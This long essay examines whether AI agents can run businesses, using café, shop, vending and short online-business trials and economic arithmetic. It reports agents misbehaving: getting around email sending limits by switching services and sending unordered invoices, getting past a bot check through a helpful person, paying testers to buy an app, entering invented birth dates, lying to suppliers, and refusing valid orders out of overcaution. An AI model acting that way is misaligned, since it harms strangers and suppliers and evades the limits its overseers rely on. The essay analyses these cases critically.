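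A loss of $40,000 in about five months is $8,000 a month, and at that rate Luna's remaining money would last another seven and a half months. This estimate is probably too favorable. If the shop's two full-time workers earn $20 an hour, their wages would come to $1,600 a week, or about $35,000 over 22 weeks. The first purchases of stock cost about $15,000, which brings the total to about $50,000 before rent, tokens or the mural. Unless the shop sold much more than the reports suggest, or the staff worked far fewer hours, Andon Labs was paying for some of this separately.

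Luna's other recorded problems were mostly failures of memory or perception. It repeatedly asked a clerk to pick up a coaster that was actually an electrical cover built into the floor. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Stan reported that Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

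### Andon Café

Another agent, Mona, has run Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. Mona started on Google's Gemini with a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona does nearly everything else. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

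AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs hoped that one-off setup costs explained most of the spending. Over the first two months, with Mona running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café paid its suppliers about $15,000 and sold about $9,000 of goods, so it was losing money even before wages, rent or tokens. Andon Labs then switched Mona to a different model.

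Some of those supplies were useless. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and, when the staff objected, suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post saying that the baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

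Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona forgot earlier orders when the record of them no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This could explain the repeated orders, and better records might prevent them. It doesn't explain the eggs, because the café had no stove and Mona either lacked that information or didn't use it.

Sales also fell. They averaged about $200 a day in the first month, and the two-month total implies about half that in the second. The newest report, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 12, 2026), says that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. The change of model did not make the café profitable. Sales may have fallen partly because curiosity brought in many of the first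 customers and because cold weather makes outdoor seating less useful.

### Tokens, wages and rent

Cheaper tokens would not save a café whose tokens cost as much as its revenue. Suppose each customer spends $7, of which $2 pays for ingredients, and the café pays $200 a day for a barista, $100 for rent and $60 for tokens. These numbers are invented, but they fit the November report, since nine such customers would bring in $63, about as much as the tokens cost. Even if the tokens were free, the café would have only $45 left after ingredients to pay $300 for the barista and rent.

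| Who runs the café | Daily costs besides ingredients | Purchases needed to break even | Daily loss with ten purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, with one barista | $360 | 72 | $310 |
| Agent with free tokens, with one barista | $300 | 60 | $250 |
| Human owner who also serves the coffee, unpaid | $100 | 20 | $50 |

Free tokens would reduce the number of purchases the café needs by only a sixth, while an owner working at the counter without pay would reduce it by nearly three-quarters. Much of a manager's value in a small café comes from also being able to make the coffee, which Mona can't do. Replacing the manager with software saves less than it seems to if the business still needs someone on site all day.

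But even the unpaid owner loses money with ten purchases a day. AP described Stockholm's coffee trade as competitive, and plenty of people have opened cafés and gift shops that too few customers wanted. Weak demand, rent and wages would threaten Andon Market under a human manager too, though someone with some retail experience would probably have put up a sign and price tags.

Both businesses have stayed open longer than one would expect from their accounts. A human owner losing money at this rate might have closed by now, or might have used savings to keep going in the hope that business would improve. Andon Labs can keep both open for as long as it wants to pay, so we can learn little about the agents from the fact that the businesses are still open.

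### Could people do better?

Lukas Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, thinks AI has already mastered the simplest of these businesses. He told Lichtenberg that six months after the first machine opened at Anthropic, it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. He estimated that AI can already run a vending company, and that it will be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in perhaps five. He conceded that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

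The second phase of Project Vend supports part of Petersson's opinion. Claudius improved quickly, and exceptional skill may not make much difference when restocking a fridge for a few hundred colleagues. But Petersson offered no accounts to show what a human would have earned from the same machine. Anthropic was more cautious in December 2025, when it wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support.

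Even if Petersson is right about the comparison, an agent that runs a tiny business as well as a person could might not earn enough to pay for an expensive model. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each. If they kept 30% of that after paying for stock, each would have had about $600, enough for six days of tokens in the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 example or nearly four months in the GPT-5.6 Luna one. Sales may well have grown since then, and a vending machine might need fewer tokens than in those examples.

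Office vending is also an easy place to start. The customers work in the building, many of them enjoy talking to the agent, and the host provides the space. Luna and Mona have to persuade strangers to come in from the street, and their businesses have kept losing money. Their results suggest that bringing in customers is harder for an agent than buying and pricing snacks, but with only two shops we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the agents and how much from the businesses Andon Labs chose for them.

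### What the sponsors provided

In every case, people supplied things that would normally cost a business money or require a legal identity.

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Space in Anthropic's offices | Three-year lease signed by Andon Labs | Lease signed by Andon Labs |
| Physical work | Restocking by human staff | Clerks employed by Andon Labs | Human baristas |
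| Help with decisions | Approval of purchases, rescue from bad deals | Reminder of forgotten rules, review of the dismissal | Baristas who caught mistaken orders |

The lease may be the most valuable thing Andon Labs provided. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the company signed the café's lease before handing over the business, as it had in San Francisco. A landlord who grants a three-year lease wants to know who will pay if the shop fails. If Luna ran out of money in its first year, someone else would still owe the rest of the rent.

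Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Andon Market's workers, so they will be paid even if Luna can't pay them. Without that guarantee, a careful applicant might ask for more money or refuse the job. After hearing about thefts from its fridge, Claudius once began negotiating with an employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

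The value of human rescue is harder to estimate because it rarely appears in the accounts. The agent behind the $1 Cybertruck had about $1,001 in its account, so honoring even a small part of its promises would have bankrupted it. Guidance from Andon Labs prevented that. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million. A single intervention can matter more to survival than months of sensible pricing, and an agent without a sponsor would have to avoid or undo every such mistake itself.

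The experiment also caused trouble for people outside it. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. Mona's application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back for revision. Willison, a software developer, argues that it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and that a human should approve any action that affects them. Suppliers may tolerate this from an amusing experiment, but they would have less patience with a hundred cafés doing the same.

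Mona could apply for the permit by itself because the police website did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to sign in to banks and public services. Where a service does require BankID, a person has to sign in for the agent.

Andon Labs has reasons to bear these costs. Its main business is testing AI models for the leading laboratories before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. A struggling shop can provide both research material and publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except marketing. If he is right, the shop may be worth keeping open even if it never makes a profit. An agent trying to support itself could not sell that publicity to anyone, and would have to close or find a business that costs less to run.

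## Short trials in which AI agents start their own businesses

An agent should be able to support itself more easily with a website than with a café, because an online business needs no lease or clerk. Two companies have tested agents on online businesses by giving them real money and a few days to find customers. Andon Labs ran one trial, and Bottleneck Labs, which publishes experiments on autonomous businesses, ran two. No agent made a profit, and most of the businesses sold nothing. It is hard to say how bad these results are, because nobody asked human founders to try the same thing.

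### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) trial compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses launched on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. The models had to think of something to sell, build a website and find buyers, and they could start more agents to share the work.

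According to Faisal, the rules banned contacting strangers who hadn't asked to hear from a business (cold outreach). They also required the businesses to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. That last requirement ruled out much of what an AI model can produce most easily.

All fifteen businesses lost money. Adding each model's revenue to its loss gives the amount it spent:

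| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Spending | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $1,711 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $1,410 | $0.09 |

In total, the models made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742. Two of Fable's businesses earned 94% of its revenue. Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports for $316 to builders who needed permits, and Same Day Funeral Programs sold two orders for $338. Fable's other five sales totaled about $44. Builders and grieving families both have deadlines, so they may have cared more about speed than buying from an established firm.

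### Why the top-ranked model sold nothing

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, and Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. A program that left all the money in the bank would have beaten all three models. Astra spent about $65 per business on advertising. According to Faisal, it also interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly and refused some orders, even though in one case a Santa actor was free within the time limit.

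Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The pessimism was justified for a 77-hour contest, since nobody made money, but it would be a poor policy for a business meant to last a year.

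Early advertising also helps a business learn whether people will buy what it sells. In Jovanovic's model of young firms, an owner finds out whether a business is any good only by running it. Fable's spending showed that some builders will pay about $79 for a permit report, while Astra learned much less about what people would buy. A ranking after 77 hours includes the money spent on finding this out but not the value of knowing it. Most human startups would also have lost money after three days.

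Astra's result contrasts sharply with that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which leads Andon Labs' rankings for the simulated vending business. The simulation supplies customers, whereas agents in MMM-Bench have to find their own. The contrast fits the idea that finding buyers is the hard part, but Astra was reluctant to spend money, so the trial did little to test how well it could find them.

### What each sale cost

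Fable's results allow a closer look at why a business with real customers still lost money. It spent $1,711 to make 11 sales:

$1,711 ÷ 11 = $156 spent per sale

$698 ÷ 11 = $63 earned per sale

Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases (its conversion rate), which implies about 650 clicks. At $63 an order, it needed 27 sales to cover its spending, so its break-even conversion rate was

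27 ÷ 650 = 4.2%

Faisal gives about 4% as the typical rate for businesses run by people. At that rate, Fable would have made about 26 sales and lost roughly $70 across all five businesses, instead of $1,013.

The calculation assumes that spending and the average order stay the same, and that extra orders cost nothing to fulfill. If each order cost $10 to fulfill, the break-even conversion rate would be 4.6%. But some of the spending was probably on one-time purchases, such as a web address. Astra spent about $24 per business on things other than advertising. If Fable spent the same amount, all of it on one-time purchases, it would need a conversion rate of only 3.9% to break even from then on.

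Luck alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. With 11 sales from 650 clicks, the true conversion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3%, all of which is below break-even. The average also conceals large differences between the five businesses:

| Fable's businesses | Sales | Earned per sale | Spent per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $79 | $113 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $169 | $421 |
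| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $9 | $65 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | – | $95 in total |

Rescheck Desk came closest to paying for itself. Two more sales would have covered the $450 it spent, so bad luck could easily account for its loss. A builder might also order again for the next house, which would require no advertising. But the best of five businesses usually looks better than it is, because it probably had some good luck.

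Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses and the largest loss. It spent about $841 of its $1,000 in just over three days. If its card processor had taken 14 days to pay out, as in the earlier spreadsheet example, it would have had about $159 left, enough for another 15 hours at the same rate of spending. The spending looks a lot like premature scaling, since the agent bought a lot of advertising before it knew how many people would order.

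Fable was still much better than Neon at turning money into sales. If the two had been equally good at it, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur only about one time in a hundred. Astra's lack of sales is weaker evidence that it was worse than Fable. At the price Fable paid per click, Astra's $325 of advertising would have bought about 120 clicks. With that many clicks and Fable's conversion rate, it would still have sold nothing about one time in eight.

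### Seven agents with $300 each

In a trial described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had its own computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments. The trial did not ban cold outreach, and the agents sent 2,797 emails.

None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and Bottleneck Labs also paid about $2,800 for inference.

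Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés, and sent unsolicited offers to job seekers after collecting about 780 of their email addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. Grok sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices.

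Other agents did very little. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Some agents in the simulations had also idled.

The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors between them, according to Bottleneck Labs. Even a good shop that sold to 4% of its visitors would have about a 64% chance of selling nothing to 11 people. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether anyone wanted the products. The agents failed at the earlier step of getting people to look at the products, despite sending thousands of emails.

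This suggests that Andon Labs' ban on cold outreach did its agents little harm. Human founders do find customers by writing to strangers, but they usually choose the recipients more carefully. The two trials used different models and products as well as different rules, so they can't show how the same agent would do with and without the ban.

### Adding the cost of inference

The $2,800 spent on inference comes to about $400 per agent over three days, or $133 a day. Including other spending, each agent used about $150 a day. If the agents had paid for their own inference, $300 would have lasted an average of two days, so a typical agent would have gone bankrupt before the trial ended.

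The losses in MMM-Bench also exclude inference, and Andon Labs did not publish its cost. If each of the fifteen businesses had used inference at the same rate as Bottleneck Labs' agents, the cost would have been about $430 over 77 hours. This is only a rough estimate because the models and workloads were different.

| Model | Average loss per business | With $430 of inference | How long $1,000 would last |
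|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $519 | 6 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $633 | 5 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $686 | 5 days |

Excluding inference costs, $1,000 would last about 36 days at Astra's rate of loss and 16 days at Fable's. Including them would raise Fable's break-even conversion rate from 4.2% to about 9.4%, more than twice the typical human rate. If these costs are roughly right, Fable would need larger orders, repeat customers or a much cheaper model to break even, even if it sold as well as people do.

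An earlier trial cost even more for its length. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours and $350 in cash to expand an existing iPhone app, GutCheck. Its cash fell by $99.50, but the total loss was $447. Inference presumably accounts for the remaining $347 or so, which the agent couldn't have covered with the $250.50 it had left.

Unlike the other agents, this one started with a working app that already had 61 users. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to promote it. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with a discounted $4.99 a year and ending at zero. It also set up a $99.50 campaign with a user-testing service that gave testers an incentive to buy the app, so it was paying people to become customers.

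A tight deadline probably encouraged this misconduct. A founder who expects to be in business next year has reason not to annoy customers or fake sales figures, but an agent with a few hours left has much less to lose. Short trials may therefore exaggerate misconduct as well as losses. The deadline can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents in the longer vending simulations also lied to suppliers with months left to run.

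### How agents reacted to limits and identity forms

Many of the obstacles in these trials were checks and limits that other companies had set, and the agents responded to them very differently. When a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Fable refused to make one up, calling it "a false statement about identity," while Neon twice entered invented birth dates. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses.

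Agents also asked people for help, despite the rule that the businesses should run without it. Astra made 21 such requests. In the GutCheck trial, the agent got permission to promote the app on a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, but an automated check for bots blocked it. It then asked the group's founder to post on its behalf. He agreed, although he had no stake in the business, and nobody had to deceive him. An agent can therefore get past a bot check if it finds a person willing to help.

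Other agents switched to a different service. When Qwen reached the sending limit on its email account, it paid for a second email service, which blocked it after another 113 messages. It then sent invoices, because the payment company would email them itself. In its reasoning, Qwen called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery." Grok used invoices for the same purpose. Both agents seem to have treated the limits as technical problems rather than as a sign that they were sending too much unwanted mail.

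The limits slowed these agents down, but Bottleneck Labs stopped them. It learned about the invoices because recipients of Qwen's messages complained, and it could shut the agents down because it controlled their computers and accounts. A rogue agent would have no such sponsor, so complaints would have to reach its email, payment or hosting providers instead.

Getting around limits didn't make the agents any money. Neon was the most independent of the three models in MMM-Bench, completing tasks that the others passed to a person, but it lost the most money. It also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Being willing to enter false details wasn't enough to make a business work, though there were too few agents to show that honesty is more profitable.

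Some of the obstacles came more from the setup than from the agent. In the GutCheck trial, the agent created a virtual payment card but couldn't get its security code because the bank's card-issuing system was broken. Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested this adequately. The agent then tried a second card, but its login had expired, and it signed in again with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. The web browser also used up the computer's memory, which the agent never noticed, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. A human founder would probably have noticed the frozen computer, but could only have called the bank about its faulty system.

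### How would a human founder have done?

None of the three trials included a control group of people with the same money, rules and deadline as the agents. Without one, the finding that all fifteen lost money could mean that the agents were bad at business, or that 77 hours is too short for almost anyone to make a profit.

The simulated vending business has a human benchmark, though it is only Andon Labs' estimate. The nearest equivalent here is the 4% conversion rate, but that is an average for established businesses, which have reviews and have had time to drop advertisements that don't work. Businesses that convert too few visitors may also stop advertising or close, which would raise the average among those that remain. A person's three-day-old website might well convert fewer than 4% of visitors, so Fable's 1.7% may be less unusual than it looks.

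The timing also makes the results harder to generalize. MMM-Bench ran at the start of the Christmas season, when people buy gifts but many businesses compete for their attention. Four of Fable's 11 sales came from Santa Picked Up, whose market would largely disappear by January. The timing matters more for Fable's number of sales than for its revenue, nearly all of which came from permit reports and funeral programs.

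The samples are small, too. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for half of Fable's losses. Without it, Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to $128, much closer to Astra's $89, so most of the gap between the top two models comes from one business. Each model's five businesses are also less informative than five businesses with different founders, because the model's habits can affect all five. Astra's caution probably reduced sales at all of its shops, which is a mild example of correlated failure.

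A useful control group would be fairly cheap. Five people could each start a business with $1,000 under Andon Labs' rules, at the same time as five agents. If the people spent about as much on advertising as Fable did and converted 4% of clicks into sales, they would make about 26 sales, compared with Fable's 11. A gap that large would arise by chance only one or two times in a hundred. The results would depend on who the people were, since experienced online sellers would probably do much better than novices.

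A reasonable guess is that a competent person would also have lost money, but less than Fable did. With a 4% conversion rate and Fable's costs, the average loss would be about $14 per business before paying the founder. A founder who worked 40 of the 77 hours and wanted $20 an hour would need another $800, compared with the agent's estimated $430 for inference. Human founders can often postpone their pay until the business earns something, but an agent without a sponsor would need its $430 that week.

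## What copying, speed and the absence of payroll change

Whatever an agent pays for inference, it can copy itself, work at machine speed and stop running up its largest bill at any time, which no human founder can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the strongest case for such advantages in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

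Patel argues that the difficulty of hiring and training talented people holds firms back today. An AI firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as it could pay for the computers to run the copies. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers. A central model could absorb what every copy had learned, so other copies wouldn't have to learn it again. Patel also borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that well-run companies don't take over the economy because they consist of people and so can't reproduce. AI firms could reproduce, and those with the best methods would multiply.

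Patel describes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and says he is only "25% sure" his account is roughly right. His main example is Google, which already has customers and cash. An agent with $1,000 and no customers would gain much less from the same abilities.

### Splitting the money among copies

Gambler's ruin gives a first estimate of what copying is worth. Suppose a firm has 20 units of cash and wins each one-unit bet with a 55% chance. The chance that it eventually loses everything is

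(0.45 ÷ 0.55)^20 = 0.018

If the firm splits into four copies with five units each, each copy has a 0.367 chance of ruin. If their luck is independent, the chance that all four are ruined is

0.367^4 = 0.018

The two results are identical because the copies together still have to lose the same 20 units. Splitting doesn't make it more likely that at least one copy survives.

Copying does let the business grow faster, since four copies place four bets at a time. A single firm could match that pace by betting four units at once, but five more losses than wins would bankrupt it, and its risk of ruin would be 37%. The four copies have a 1.8% risk of all being ruined, although there is an 84% chance that at least one of them closes. The lower risk depends on the copies' results being independent. If they always win and lose together, they are equivalent to the single firm betting four units, and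 their risk is also 37%.

Most new businesses don't begin with favorable odds. Suppose each business idea has a 10% chance of being good. A firm with a good idea has a 55% chance of winning each bet, while a firm with a bad idea has a 45% chance and always closes eventually.

| Use of the 20 units | Chance that at least one firm survives |
|---|---|
| One firm | 9.8% |
| Four copies with the same idea and independent luck | 9.8% |
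| Four copies with the same idea and the same luck | 6.3% |
| Four firms with different ideas | 23% |

The higher chance of survival comes from trying more ideas, which a single firm can also do. If it tried four ideas one after another and spent at most five units on each, it would have the same 23% chance, but copies would get the answer sooner.

A firm that tries ideas one at a time can also learn from its failures. Suppose each failure raises the chance that the next idea is good, from 10% to 15%, then 20%, then 25%. The chance that one of the four ideas survives is then 38%. Copies that launch on the same day can't learn this way, because none of them has failed yet. Patel's central model would therefore be most useful to copies that launched in stages.

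The cost of starting each business limits how many an agent can usefully launch. If each launch uses one unit of the agent's money, the chance that at least one firm survives is 20% with four firms but only 17% with ten, because each of the ten has just one unit left to bet. Even an agent that can copy itself for free has to pay for a web address and some advertising for each business.

### Correlated failure

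These calculations assume that four agents would come up with four different ideas, each equally likely to be good. Agents that share a model, or use models trained in similar ways, may instead choose similar ideas and make the same mistakes.

Studies of AI models' wrong answers suggest this is a serious problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This may be the most relevant result for a business, because predicting whether an event will happen is fairly similar to predicting whether a product will sell. However, GPT-4o is an old model.

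A simple rule turns such correlations into business survival. Let φ be the chance that all four agents settle on equally good or equally bad ideas because they reasoned alike, and suppose they otherwise choose independently. The chance that at least one survives is

φ × 9.8% + (1 − φ) × 23%

If φ is 0.2, as it might be for four people, the result is 20%. If φ is 0.77, the result is 13%, which isn't much better than a single firm. The calculation assumes that the quality of business ideas is as correlated as forecasting errors, and nobody has measured whether it is.

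Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a weaker correlation on a different task. He had nine models from seven developers judge the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.391. He then used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

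By the same formula, four models are worth about 1.8 independent judges, and adding more models can't raise that above 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8. In the business calculation, a correlation of 0.391 gives an 18% chance of survival, so using models from different developers preserves some of the benefit of trying several ideas.

Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. An owner who had 15 agents vote on a business plan could therefore do worse than one who asked the best agent.

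Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen concluded that the gains come from adding models that fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models doesn't help much.

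Models may become more likely to make the same mistakes as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

An owner can easily keep similar agents from running similar businesses by giving each copy a different idea from a list. The copies would probably still respond to customers in the same way as each other, though. If a customer talked one copy into giving away a game console, the same words would probably work on the others. The similarity also makes the problem easier to fix, because one new rule about discounts would protect every copy.

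Copies can also fail together if they depend on the same outside service, such as a payment account. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a payment company closes an agent's account for good. If the four copies with favorable odds share one account, the chance that all of them fail rises from 1.8% to 6.7%. If each has its own account and the closures are independent, the chance rises only to 2.5%. A hundred copies sharing one account would still have at least a 5% chance of failing together. Separate accounts therefore help, but an agent has to get each one approved, and a company that notices they are connected may close them all.

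### What it costs copies to work together

Copies could divide the work of one business instead of running separate ones. This would avoid the slow training of new managers that Penrose thought limited a firm's growth, but the copies would have to tell one another what they know. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much having to communicate lowers performance. They gave 11 models puzzles that one copy could usually solve alone, then split the facts between two copies that could exchange messages. The success rate of the weakest models fell by about half, and that of stronger models fell by less.

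The copies could do the reasoning, but they communicated badly. They made up facts that neither had been given, didn't ask each other for missing information, and accepted answers without checking them. Telling them to avoid these mistakes closed a substantial part of the gap, so some of the problem is easy to fix.

Losses can be larger in practical work. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each had to add a feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. Those models are now dated, but *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), whose tests included the newer GPT-6 Astra, found that more capable models often recognized a problem in a team and still failed to deal with it properly.

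Whether a team of agents helps depends mostly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools and the amount of computing the same. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis that could be divided into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depended on the previous one. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that used many tools, such as business workflows with 16 tools.

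An agent business has both parallel and sequential work. Ten copies of the agent could write ten permit reports at once. But choosing a product, negotiating its cost, setting a price and writing the advertisement have to happen roughly in that order, because each step depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a threshold of this kind correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of test cases on two benchmarks. If this holds more widely, teams will help less as models improve, which is the opposite of what Patel expects. But the benchmarks gave every team a fixed amount of computing, whereas a rich firm could buy more.

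A self-supporting agent has to pay for any extra agents it runs, so it matters how the bill grows as it adds them. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build the same web applications. On most tasks, the number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they treat as the efficient size. But a self-supporting agent pays for the total number of tokens, which kept rising as the team grew. One agent was the cheapest way to build an application, and extra agents were worth paying for only if they made it better or finished it sooner.

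Developers give similar advice. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic warns in its documentation that a team's token use grows in proportion to its size and that the benefits diminish beyond a handful of agents. OpenAI recommends extra agents for separate pieces of work and warns against them when the agents would often need to change the same material. *Avalon-M1* also describes a project in which 16 agents working in parallel all got stuck on the same bug.

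Patel believes that a firm made of copies would have no employees working against its interests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* casts some doubt on this. Its agents were all told to maximize the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by helping one another. Teams using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while teams using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely fixed the problem, and the models are old, so this shows only that copies don't automatically cooperate.

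Copies of a self-supporting agent would also have to share a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams whose members each worked for a different researcher but drew on one overnight allowance of tokens. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent handling everyone's requests achieved 64%. Larger teams were also more passive. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

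Copies working for one owner would have fewer conflicts than these agents, which had different people to please. But when Paliskara and colleagues added a leader instructed to put the most valuable work first, even teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. A business run by copies would probably need a manager too, even if the manager was another copy.

### Waiting for other people

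An agent's speed shortens only the work it does itself. Suppose a founder spends ten working days building a product and a website, advertises for 14 days to see whether anyone buys, and waits another 14 days for the card processor to pay, for a total of 38 days. An agent that did the building in an hour, 80 times as fast, would still need 28 days, about a quarter less than the founder.

The advertising takes time partly because a business needs many visitors to learn how many will buy. Suppose an agent wants to know whether 4% of visitors will buy, which might be enough to support the business, or only 2%, which would not. After 100 clicks, it would expect four sales in one case and two in the other, and luck could easily hide the difference. After 400 clicks, it would expect 16 or eight, which is usually enough to tell. In the November trial, Claude Fable 5.2 paid about $2.60 per click,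 so 400 clicks would cost a little over $1,000.

An agent with $1,000 would thus run out of money before it finished testing one idea, however fast it worked. Buying the clicks in a day instead of two weeks would only spend the money sooner, and there probably wouldn't be enough searches to do that, since very few builders need a permit report on any given day.

Faster work also increases growth only slightly when payment is slow. If a person takes two days to fill an order and the payment processor pays 14 days later, the money comes back after 16 days. An agent that fills the order immediately gets it back after 14. If the processor paid after two days instead, the person would wait four days and the agent two, so working faster helps more when payment is quick.

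Reputation takes even longer to build. Reviews come from completed orders, and a business can't have a record of five years' reliable service until it is five years old. An agent could fake reviews in minutes, but that would be fraud and would put the accounts it depends on at risk. Patel accepts a version of this limit when he writes that a firm's internal planning needs the market as a "slower but unbiased outer feedback loop", because otherwise the firm may become very good at carrying out plans that make no money.

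Speed helps most when customers will pay for it, as the buyers of Fable's permit reports and funeral programs may have. An agent can also answer a customer at three in the morning.

But speed also increases the damage from a bad decision. The gambler's ruin formula depends only on the odds and the number of losses a firm can survive, so an agent that makes ten bets a day instead of one has the same chance of eventual ruin, but any ruin comes sooner. People watching the agent also have less time to notice a problem, as Bottleneck Labs learned when its agents sent thousands of emails in three days.

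### Inference as a wage

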